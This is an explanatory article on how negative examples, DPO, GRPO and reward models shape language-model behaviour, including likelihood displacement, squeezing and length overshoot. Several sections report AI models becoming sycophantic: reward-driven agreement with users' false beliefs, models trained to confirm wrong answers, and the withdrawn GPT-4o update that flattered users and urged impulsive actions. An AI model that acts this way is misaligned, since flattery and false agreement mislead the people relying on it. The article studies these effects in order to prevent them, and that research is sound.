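In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, so its mistakes can serve as negative examples. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of positive and negative examples separately by training copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 math problems. They trained one copy only to make its correct answers more likely, and another only to make its wrong answers less likely. The table shows the share of test problems each copy solved in a single attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

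| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (PPO, a standard method) | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

The copy trained on wrong answers never received a reward for a correct one, yet it did nearly as well as PPO on the first attempt. The copy trained on right answers improved on the first attempt, but its answers became less varied, so it no longer solved some problems even in 256 attempts.

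Zhu and colleagues explain the result by following the scores of single tokens. Suppose the model has just written a token with probability p as part of a wrong answer. The training step then changes the scores by

change for the written token = −η × p × (1 − p)

change for any other token = +η × p × (that token's probability)

where η sets the size of the step. The other tokens gain in proportion to how likely they already were. In this invented example, the right answer is 4, two models have each just answered 5, and η is 2.

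| Answer | Model that nearly knows | Model that doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (wrong, just given) | 50% → 32% | 50% → 30% |
| 4 (right) | 30% → 43% | 5% → 5% |
| 6 (wrong) | 15% → 19% | 40% → 59% |
| Anything else | 5% → 6% | 5% → 5% |

The first model improves because the right answer was its most likely alternative, though its other wrong answer also becomes more likely. In the second model, most of the probability moves to another wrong answer, 6. The model will soon answer 6 and be penalized for that too, but a model with many plausible mistakes may take a long time to reach the right answer. Similarly, penalizing one flattering sentence would make the model's other likely sentences more probable, and some of those may also be flattering.

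This training has an advantage over DPO because it stops changing the model on a problem once the model no longer gets it wrong, so it is less likely to overshoot. But Zhu and colleagues used two models that were already strong at mathematics, and they recommend their weighted version for such models.

### Keeping only the right answers

A simpler approach is to have the model write several answers to each problem, then train it only on the correct ones. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared this with GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

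Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on three mathematics tests rose from 23.6% to 56.1% with an improved version of the filtering method, and to 56.3% with GRPO. The score rose faster with filtering for about the first 100 rounds. By then the filtering-trained model's answers had become much less varied, which left it fewer new approaches to learn from, and GRPO overtook filtering. GRPO's negative examples added little to the final score, but they kept the model trying different approaches.

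Bad examples could also do harm. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned much better when the researchers left out problems on which all of its answers were wrong. On such problems, a model is most likely to resemble the second model in the invented example. GRPO skips these problems automatically, because no answer scores better than the average.

In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) removed the negative half of GRPO and trained three small models on 1,800 grade-school problems. The smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 19.8 on average before training, 25.6 after normal GRPO, and 17.0 after GRPO without the negative half. The other two lost much less from the removal, scoring 35.7 instead of 37.3 and 19.8 instead of 20.1.

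Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is essential, but another of their runs weakens that claim. When they trained the smallest model on the raw rewards, which are never negative, its score rose to 22.6. The scoring system may explain the difference. A correct answer earned 1 point and a correct format 0.1. If all of a weak model's answers to a problem are wrong, the correctly formatted ones still score above average, and GRPO's rescaling turns that small advantage into a full-sized reward. When the negative rewards are removed, training on other problems no longer makes those mistakes less likely.

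### A bad example must lower a probability

A bad reply isn't automatically a negative example. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) reports training Qwen2.5-14B to imitate 19,000 solutions that all ended in wrong answers. The model got much better at mathematics, though it did 5% to 10% worse than a copy trained on correct solutions. The wrong solutions contained useful habits, such as checking earlier steps and trying other approaches, and the model learned those along with the flaws.

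Labeling the bad behavior as bad doesn't necessarily help either. Enkhbayar (*Learning from Negative Examples*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a mix of clean code and code with security flaws. In one version of the data, the flawed code came with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Enkhbayar then asked the model for new programs, such as database queries, and counted how many had the flaws.

| Material added to the clean code | New programs with the flaws |
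|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Flawed code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Flawed code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, as in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Extra examples of secure code | 10.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning makes both the warning and the code that follows it more likely. After training with warnings, the model copied the warning format into all its outputs. This may explain why the warning didn't work like an inoculation prompt, which a developer can remove after training. Here the model wrote the warning itself, recreating the situation in which it had learned to write flawed code.

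The experiment was small: all the rates are multiples of 1/30, which suggests 30 outputs per version. A sample that size is enough to show that the warnings failed to prevent learning, but too small to show that the warnings had no effect, or that descriptions and secure code made any difference. Enkhbayar tested only code and only models with up to 3 billion parameters. A larger model might make more use of the warning's meaning.

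Hamdan and Yuret show how the same kind of text can be useful. They scored each option by its log-probability in the model trained on correct science answers minus its log-probability in the copy trained on wrong ones, so an option scored lower if the copy gave it a high probability. Accuracy rose to 81%, compared with 66% for the first model alone.

Near misses worked best as bad examples. When the copy had instead learned text from an unrelated test, accuracy reached only about 70%. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) likewise favors plausible mistakes and proposes training a model to write well-formed solutions that end in wrong answers.

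Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points. Hamdan and Yuret think so few examples can't have taught the model new science, so they must have brought out knowledge it already had. The copy may also have learned how test writers word wrong options, which would help on this test but not in conversation. The method only chooses among given answers and can't easily generate new ones.

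### Penalizing drift

Another option is to keep the good examples but use them differently. In a 2025 project separate from the reward-hacking experiment, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to teach a model something narrow without changing its behavior elsewhere. In one test, they trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice and tried to keep its other answers harmless. They had about 300 examples of good behavior.

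When these examples were simply mixed into the training data, the model learned them but still misbehaved on other prompts. Weighting the examples heavily enough to stop this made the model worse at what the rest of the training was meant to teach.

A KL penalty did better than both mixing and the more elaborate methods. It raises the loss when the model's next-token probabilities on the good examples differ from those of its original version.

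An invented case suggests why the penalty protects more than imitation does. Suppose the original model gives one honest reply 60% of the time, a second honest reply 35% and a flattering reply 5%. Training on other examples changes these figures to 60%, 10% and 30%. If the imitation example contains the first reply, the imitation loss does not change, because that reply is still at 60%. The penalty grows because it also counts the other two replies. It can therefore hold down a bad reply that nobody has written out, provided the original model rarely gave it.

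None of the methods removed the tradeoff between learning the task and avoiding side effects. The choice of examples also mattered. In a second test, the researchers used the greatest-common-divisor data previously used to train Gemma 2B to confirm users' wrong answers. This behavior spread to other mathematics and, less strongly, to capital cities and medical advice. Examples of correcting users about divisors prevented it on divisor problems, but examples about capital cities did not. The results varied widely between runs, but they agree with the refusal experiments, in which closely matched look-alike prompts gave the most protection.

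### When good examples are enough

Good examples can be enough if the model already gives the desired reply fairly often, because training then only has to make that reply more common. They can also be enough if the near miss occurs on different prompts, because the developer can then train on correct replies to those prompts. If the original model didn't have the fault, a drift penalty may keep it from appearing.

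When a good reply and a near miss answer the same prompt in almost the same words, training a model to imitate the good reply can strengthen both, and more examples of the same kind won't separate them. For example, two replies might comfort the frightened diabetic in similar words, but only one tells them where to get insulin. The OLMo-2 results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

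In such cases, training has to make the bad reply less likely relative to the good one. The best negative examples are plausible mistakes that the model actually makes. A program can find these in mathematics, but someone has to judge whether each reply is flattery, and judges may disagree about where kindness ends and flattery begins. Most of the controlled evidence comes from mathematics, reply length and formatting, so it is still uncertain how well it predicts the effect on flattery.

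## Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never"

A rejected reply often closely resembles the chosen one, and penalizing it can make the chosen reply less likely too. Razin and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called likelihood displacement, with one-word answers. They first fine-tuned three models to give suitable answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with one pair of answers. The prompt gave a statement related to the idea that the ends justify the means and asked whether the model would say it. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten different prompts and discarded unstable runs.

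| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen answer | Similar words that gained | Other words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 96% → 27% | "yes" | |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "No" after a space | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 77% | "yes" | |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | "yes" | |
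| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Much of the lost probability went to the same answer in another form, because a model treats "No", "no" and "No" after a space as different tokens. Words with a different meaning gained probability only when the two answers in the pair meant nearly the same thing.

The reversals were brief. After five steps of learning to prefer "No" over "Never", OLMo had become an average of 40 percentage points more likely to answer "Yes" across eight runs. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the three biggest gainers, and lowercase "no" had gained 90 points. In Gemma, "yes" and "Yeah" were among the early top gainers in only one or two of ten runs. The table shows the largest fall between any two steps, not the net change. Llama's "Sure", for example, ended well above where it had started.

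Other researchers had blamed likelihood displacement on long replies, training with many examples, or the initial fine-tuning. The first two can't explain why the chosen answer's probability fell in training with one prompt and one-word answers. The initial fine-tuning can't explain it either, because the probability of chosen answers also fell in models that had skipped that step.

### Why "Yes" can gain

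A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called a vector, and has another vector for each token in its vocabulary. It scores a token by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. This sum, called the dot product, is large when the vectors point in similar directions.

DPO moves the prompt's vector along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". This changes the score of any token by

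change in score = η × [token's vector · (vector of "No" − vector of "Never")]

where η is the step size. In this invented example, each vector has only two numbers, one for how strongly the word denies something and one for how plain it is. The difference between "No" and "Never" is then −1 for denial and +1 for plainness, and η is 1.

| Word | Denial | Plainness | Change in score | Probability |
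|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 2 | 1 | −1 | 85% → 24% |
| "Never" | 3 | 0 | −3 | 10% → 0.4% |
| "Yes" | −2 | 1 | +3 | 5% → 76% |

This would be progress under DPO's objective, because "No" went from 8.5 times as likely as "Never" to 63 times as likely. But "No" and "Never" share most of what makes "No" a denial, so subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels it. The remaining difference is "plainer and less negative", which describes "Yes" better than "No".

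Razin and colleagues found a similar pattern in real vectors, which have far more numbers. In every model and pair in the first table, more of the difference lay at right angles to the chosen word's vector than along it. For "No" over "Never", Gemma's difference measured 3.14 at right angles and 0.16 along the vector. OLMo's measured 2.26 and 1.62, yet its "No" fell much further. This measure alone therefore doesn't predict how much damage the training does.

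The example also leaves out an opposing effect. Training adjusts the words' own vectors, which directly raises the score of "No". Razin and colleagues prove that if the prompt's vector stayed fixed, the chosen word in this one-prompt case would never become less likely. Any drop in its probability therefore comes from changing the prompt's vector, which all the words share.

### How far this resembles peak shift

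Spence's theory explains peak shift in Hanson's pigeons by subtracting inhibition from excitation, much as DPO subtracts the rejected word's vector from the preferred word's. In both cases, the response moves away from the negative example and can move past the positive one. The effect is generally stronger when the two examples are similar.

Hanson fixed wavelength as the scale in advance, but nobody fixed a scale for these words. They could be ordered "Never", "No", "Maybe", "Yes", which would put "Yes" on the far side of "No" from "Never". But any two words differ in strength, length, formality and much else, and the update reflects all these differences at once. OLMo's probability also didn't move to the next word in this order, since "Maybe" was never among the words that gained the most.

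The changes also differ in size and direction. The birds' peak moved by about 10 nanometers, to a color much like the rewarded one, whereas OLMo briefly favored the opposite of what the training was meant to produce. A pigeon can peck quickly at every color, so pecking faster at 540 nanometers doesn't require pecking slower at 550. The probabilities of a model's answers must add up to 100%, so when some rise, others must fall, and the chosen answer can be among those that fall.

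### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse harmful requests more often. They took about 435 such requests from a test called SORRY-Bench and had each model write two replies to each one. If one reply refused and the other complied, they made the refusal the chosen reply. If both refused or both complied, they used a reward model to pick the better one.

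After one pass of DPO through the training requests, Llama's refusal rate on them fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on held-out requests.

For over 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals. These pairs could only teach the models to prefer one refusal to another, like "No" over "Never", and some of the probability that refusals lost went to compliance. The refusal rate fell whether the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of compliant replies.

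The researchers used the highest learning rate that kept training stable, so a lower rate might have done less damage. They don't claim that displacement usually has such effects, and many developers have used DPO successfully.

### A similarity score for pairs

To find the harmful pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = (S₊ · S₋) − (S₊ · S₊)

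S₊ is the sum of the model's internal vectors at each token of the chosen reply, and S₋ is the same sum for the rejected reply. The score is the dot product of S₊ and S₋ minus the squared length of S₊. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen reply's probability. If S₊ has length 2 and S₋ points the same way with length 3, the score is 6 − 4 = 2. If they are at right angles, the score is 0 − 4 = −4.

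The researchers tested the score on ordinary preference data by training models on groups of 512 pairs with low, middling or high scores. The higher a group's score, the more the chosen replies' probability fell, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Neither the difference in wording between the two replies nor a comparison of only the model's final internal vectors predicted the fall.

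The score also tends to be high when the rejected reply is longer than the chosen one, because the vectors for different replies mostly point in similar directions. Razin and colleagues therefore adjusted the score for length before using it on the refusal data.

### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe the same problem in terms of gradient similarity. Let g₊ be the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the chosen reply's log-probability fastest, and g₋ the same for the rejected reply. After one small DPO step,

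change in log p(chosen) ≈ C × (g₊ · g₊ − g₊ · g₋)

change in log p(rejected) ≈ C × (g₊ · g₋ − g₋ · g₋)

where C is a positive number that depends on the step size. The shared term, g₊ · g₋, is the gradient similarity of the two replies. Yuan and colleagues call this link gradient entanglement. Here are some invented values, with C set to 1:

| Case | g₊ · g₊ | g₋ · g₋ | g₊ · g₋ | Chosen | Rejected |
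|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less similar replies | 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 |
| More similar replies | 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| More similar, larger chosen gradient | 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

The gap between the replies grows in every row, but in the last row preference training also makes the rejected reply more likely than it was before, which is the outcome a developer most wants to avoid. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on summaries, the chosen and rejected summaries both became more likely in Mistral 7B and less likely in Llama-3 8B.

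They also tested what makes two replies entangled by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the replies were just "Positive." and "Negative.", the correct one became more likely. When they were "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", the correct one became less likely, and adding "based on my judgement" to both made it fall further. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical. Training makes the shared words more likely in one reply and less likely in the other, so long replies that differ in a single phrase are a poor way to teach that difference.

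The formula doesn't fully explain this result. According to the measured gradients, the correct reply should still have become more likely in the longer versions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation, which holds for small steps, was too inaccurate here.

### The squeezing effect

Displacement can also occur because of how softmax redistributes probability when training pushes down a reply that is already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. A step of size 1 against a reply lowers its score by one minus its probability and raises every other reply's score by that other reply's probability.

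If a model has three possible replies, A, B and C, with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, a training step against C lowers its score by 0.95 and raises the scores of A and B by 0.80 and 0.15.

| Reply | Before | After a step against C | After a step against A instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 74% |
| B | 15% | 9% | 20% |
| C | 5% | 1% | 6% |

B loses probability even though nothing penalized it, because A's score rises much more than B's. A training step against A has the opposite effect and raises the probability of both other replies.

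If B is the chosen reply, DPO also pushes it up. With one-word replies, this would be enough to protect B, because its score would rise by 1, C's would fall by 1 and A's would stay the same, leaving B at 33%. But longer replies soon diverge, so most of the rejected tokens follow text that isn't in the chosen reply. DPO pushes those tokens down without pushing up an alternative at the same point.

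Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in the same models they had used to study supervised fine-tuning. During DPO, every kind of reply they tracked became less likely. But when they recorded the model's most likely next token at every point in each chosen reply, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. These tokens don't necessarily form a good reply, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration of probability on them may be why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

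The pigeon results suggested that rejecting a reply the model would almost never write should cause little overshoot. But the squeezing effect is strongest when the rejected reply is unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise attributes this effect to "easy negatives" in models that handle both images and text, because DPO doesn't always reduce its push against them enough. Both predictions may be right, since squeezing strengthens whatever the model already favored rather than replies just beyond the chosen one.

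### Remedies

One remedy is to make the rejected replies more likely before penalizing them. Ren and Sutherland first trained a model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected replies, then ran DPO as usual. With ChatGPT as the judge, this model's replies beat those of a normally trained model 47% of the time before DPO, 69% after four passes of DPO, and 67% after six. With Claude as the judge, they won 60% of the time after four passes and 54% after six.

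Using the model's own replies as negatives should help for the same reason, since a model mostly generates replies it assigns high probability. But the refusal experiment also used the models' own replies, and refusals still fell sharply. Using them reduces squeezing but doesn't stop a drop in one reply's probability from lowering the probability of a similar reply.

Razin and colleagues tested three other remedies on the refusal data. They added a term to the DPO loss that trains the model to imitate the chosen reply, kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, or replaced the pairs with human-labeled ones in which one reply refused and the other complied.

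| Training | Chosen replies' log-probability, Gemma | Chosen replies' log-probability, Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO with imitation term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Prevented the drop |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger increase than with the imitation term |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Prevented the drop |

Filtering increased refusals more than the imitation term did, even though the chosen refusals became far less likely. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals, so the displacement was harmless. Good behavior therefore doesn't require preventing displacement if the model learns the right distinction from the pairs.

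The filter kept only about 18 pairs per model, and refusals fell again when the researchers kept more than 15% of the data. The filter might therefore be hard to use on a dataset that has to teach many things. The comparison with the human-labeled pairs is also inexact, because the researchers trained on those pairs at a fifth of the learning rate.

The imitation term can also make the rejected reply more likely when the two replies are similar. In the second row of the entanglement table, doubling the push on the chosen reply raises its result from −1 to +3 and the rejected reply's from −4 to +1. A developer who adds this term should check that the rejected behavior is still becoming rarer.

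### Displacement in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning draws its negative examples from the model's current answers, which should limit squeezing. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, still found displacement. They had three small models answer each math problem eight times, applied a single GRPO step, and measured how much the likelihood of the correct answers changed. For some problems, that likelihood barely rose or even fell. It usually rose much more when they left out the penalties for wrong answers.

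The most harmful wrong answers were nearly right. One model was asked how many odd primes are below 30. It listed the primes correctly but then left out 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalizes every token of such an answer equally, including the correct steps.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1% on five math tests with the full penalties, 39.8% with none, and 41.9% with penalties reduced only for the tokens that most hurt the correct answers. The largest gain from this selective reduction was in Qwen2.5-3B, from 33.9% to 36.3%, but nearly all of it came from one test that appears to have only 40 questions, since its scores move in steps of 2.5 points. The evidence that displacement occurs is stronger than the evidence that selectively reducing penalties improves results.

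Displacement seems to do more damage when a model uses a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four versions of Qwen2.5 with GRPO to look up facts, and the reward collapsed within 300 steps in all four. In a run they examined closely, correct answers became less likely between steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed this early sign.

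By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers started with a query that found the same documents as a correct answer's query, so penalizing the whole answer also penalized a good search. The researchers added a penalty for making a search or reply less likely when it came from an answer with an average or better reward. This prevented the collapse and raised the larger base model's average score on seven question sets from 35% to 48%. The result supports their explanation, but the penalty also keeps the model from changing too quickly, which could stabilize training for other reasons.

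Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing also narrows the range of solutions a model tries. They alternated GRPO with training the model to imitate its own answers, favoring unlikely ones, much as Ren and Sutherland had trained a model on rejected replies before DPO. On one olympiad-level test, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then solved 63% of the problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 53% after GRPO alone.

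The improvement doesn't prove that negative examples caused the narrowing. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, rewarding only right answers narrowed a model's range without any negative examples, and imitating unlikely answers might counteract that kind of narrowing too.

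## Overshoot in rewarded styles

Preference training can make a style much stronger than it was in the replies people chose. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on two sets of human comparisons, one of chat replies and one of summaries. On average, the chosen chat replies were 5% longer than the rejected ones, and the chosen summaries were 8% longer. After training, the models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

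This resembles Hanson's result, in which pigeons pecked fastest at a color slightly beyond the rewarded one. But in peak shift, the response weakens again farther from the rewarded stimulus. A model's replies might instead become longer, more flattering or more agreeable because its training score keeps rising with those qualities.

### A score with no peak

Training a reward model is much like discrimination training. The chosen reply corresponds to the rewarded stimulus (S+), the rejected reply to the unrewarded stimulus (S−), and the score to the pecking rate. One difference is that pecking at the S+ brings food regardless of how it compares with the S−, whereas a comparison shows only that one reply is better than another.

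Suppose that when two replies differ by 100 words, people prefer the longer one 73% of the time. Since σ(1) is 0.73, a reward model that goes only by length can fit these choices with a score that rises by 0.01 per word. If all the compared replies have between 150 and 250 words, the data don't show where the rise should stop. If the score keeps rising at the same rate, a 1,000-word reply scores 8 points more than a 200-word one. Like the rule "the greener, the more likely" that some people infer from colors, this score has no peak.

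How far the language model then moves depends on a second setting. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model departs from its original version, and β has the same role in DPO. Park and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result of this tradeoff:

new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × e^(reward / penalty weight)

Here ∝ means "in proportion to", since the results must still be scaled to sum to one. Suppose the original model's reply lengths follow a bell curve with an average of 200 words and a spread (standard deviation) of 50 words, the reward is 0.01 per word, and the penalty weight is 0.25. The table compares each length with 200 words.

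| Length in words | Original frequency | Extra reward | Multiplier | New frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 250 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| 300 | 0.14 | 1 | 55 | 7.4 |
| 350 | 0.011 | 1.5 | 403 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 0.0003 | 2 | 2,981 | 1 |

The new lengths form a bell curve of the same width around 300 words. In general, the average moves by

reward per word × spread² / penalty weight = 0.01 × 2,500 / 0.25 = 100 words

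The original model wrote more than 300 words about 2% of the time, and the new one does so half the time. Replies now cluster around 300 words only because the penalty balances the reward there. Without the penalty, a 400-word reply would score higher.

Suppose the score is instead −0.0001 × (length − 250)², which peaks at 250 words. Near 200 words, it also rises by about 0.01 per extra word, so a developer who looked only at replies of about that length could hardly tell the two scores apart.

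| Penalty weight | Average length, straight-line score | Average length, score with a peak at 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 217 |
| 0.25 | 300 | 233 |
| 0.125 | 400 | 240 |
| 0.05 | 700 | 245 |

Park and colleagues likewise got longer answers with smaller values of β. Both scores predict some increase, but the straight line better fits answers that are twice as long as the examples.

The score that DPO trains implicitly is β times the change in a reply's log-probability from the frozen copy. Length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in this score among the trained model's own answers, but had little or no relation to it among the replies in the training data. A developer who checked for a length bias only on the training data would have missed it.

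### Reward models that prefer short answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and found that changing the comparisons can reverse the length bias. For each grade-school math problem, they compared an incorrect answer with two versions of a correct one, one of ordinary length and one padded to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should pick the correct answer equally often whether or not it is padded.

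An older reward model picked an answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer reward models, whose developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for long answers, picked an answer less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues reduced both biases by finding the average difference in a reward model's internal activity between padded and concise answers, then removing that direction. The approach also helped with a bias against answers that express uncertainty, but it worked poorly for sycophancy, which the researchers think depends more on context. The straight-line calculation may therefore describe length better than sycophancy.

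*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias can redirect training toward other features that tend to accompany high ratings. The paper cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two ways of reducing length bias made reward models less accurate overall. On prompts where people wanted a longer reply, the failure rate more than doubled.

### The same calculation for agreement

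Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general version of the calculation. When the penalty is strong, the average amount of any trait changes by about its covariance with the reward, divided by the penalty weight. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together in the original model's replies. For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, such as agreement with a user's false belief, this becomes

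change in rate ≈ rate × (1 − rate) × reward gap / penalty weight

where the reward gap is the average score of agreeing replies minus that of correcting ones. With a gap of 0.1 and a penalty weight of 0.25, a model that agrees 20% of the time moves up by about 6 percentage points. One that agrees 1% of the time moves up by only 0.4 points, so a model that almost always corrects the user is fairly safe from a slight bias in the reward.

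With a weaker penalty, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can raise the rate of agreement even if correcting replies score better on average.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake higher than correction. They added a user's mistaken view to factual questions, then had a model write 64 replies to each question that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The replies that endorsed the mistake had a higher average score for about 30% to 40% of the questions.

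The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. When they chose from more replies, the kept reply agreed with the user more often on questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. The same reward can therefore increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others, which an overall average could hide.

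Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to the people who compare replies. Raters may choose agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's false belief. The second cause should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, but they did not test this.

They also calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep the model from becoming more sycophantic. Applying this penalty would require reliably detecting agreement during training, which is difficult when the user only hints at a view.

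### Traits that people rewarded in PRISM-X

Real people's ratings can produce similar changes. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used preference training to make two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from ratings that 1,500 people had given to replies from 21 language models in 2023. One version was trained on everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also adapted to each user.

Two years after the original ratings, 530 of the same people, from 52 countries, chatted with both versions. They also chatted with the original model and with one that had a description of the user in its prompt. They didn't know which model was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the original model and the personalized version 5.8 points above it.

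The trained models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a person would choose a first reply by 1.57. Much of the trained models' advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for length, especially for the pooled version.

GPT-5.4 also scored the replies from 1 to 10 on four traits, including relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend rather than a tool. The table shows how the trained models differed from the other two, and the difference in people's ratings associated with a one-point difference in each trait, after adjusting for length and the other traits.

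| Trait | Change with preference training | Associated change in rating per point | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 | +2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 | +1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 | +0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No clear effect | |

Training increased the three traits that people rewarded. Specificity, which is mostly desirable, contributed the most, but sycophancy also increased. The last column is only a rough guide because its figures are correlations, and people may have liked the replies for other reasons.

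These results don't show peak shift, because Kirk and colleagues compared the trained models to models without this training, not to the replies that people had chosen in 2023. The trained models may have moved toward those replies without passing them. Length also increased much less than in Park and colleagues' experiment, possibly because the 2023 models were told to stay under 50 words, which left less difference in length to learn from.

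Small changes could still accumulate. Kirk and colleagues describe a cycle in which people reward a trait, training amplifies it, and people reward it again in the new model's replies. If a developer trained on each new round of ratings and measured the penalty from the latest model, replies would grow by another 100 words every round under the straight-line score in the earlier example.

### The GPT-4o update

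OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because of this kind of problem. It started releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

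The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says user feedback can favor agreeable replies, and the model's memory of earlier chats can sometimes make sycophancy worse.

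The length example shows how adding a reward can have this effect, even when nobody adds a negative example. Suppose a developer starts with the score that peaks at 250 words, then adds user feedback worth 0.01 per word. The combined score peaks at 300 words. If the original score then counts for only half as much, the peak moves to 350.

Most of OpenAI's tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user tests look good.

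The episode shows that a reward can increase flattery in a widely used product, but it is weak evidence about the mechanism. OpenAI changed several things at once and gave only an early assessment of the cause. Users also give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to one reply at a time, so the ratings lack the matched pairs that would make this a close parallel to discrimination training.

### Overshoot that helps

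Going further than the training examples helps when a model can hardly have too much of the trait, as with accuracy. Geng and colleagues, who ran the experiment with headings, propose the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that a model can learn from the difference between two mediocre replies to outdo both.

In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs of replies. The better reply in each pair came from a small model and the worse one from an even smaller model. Before this training, Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 57.2 on 11 standard tests.

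| Chosen replies from | Score of that model | Rejected replies from | Score of that model | Tülu after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.5 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.5 | Llama-3.2-1B | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.8 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 34.3 | 59.3 |

In every row, Tülu ended up better than both models that wrote its examples. In the first row, its score was also slightly higher than the 63.0 that Tülu's developers had reached with replies from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge.

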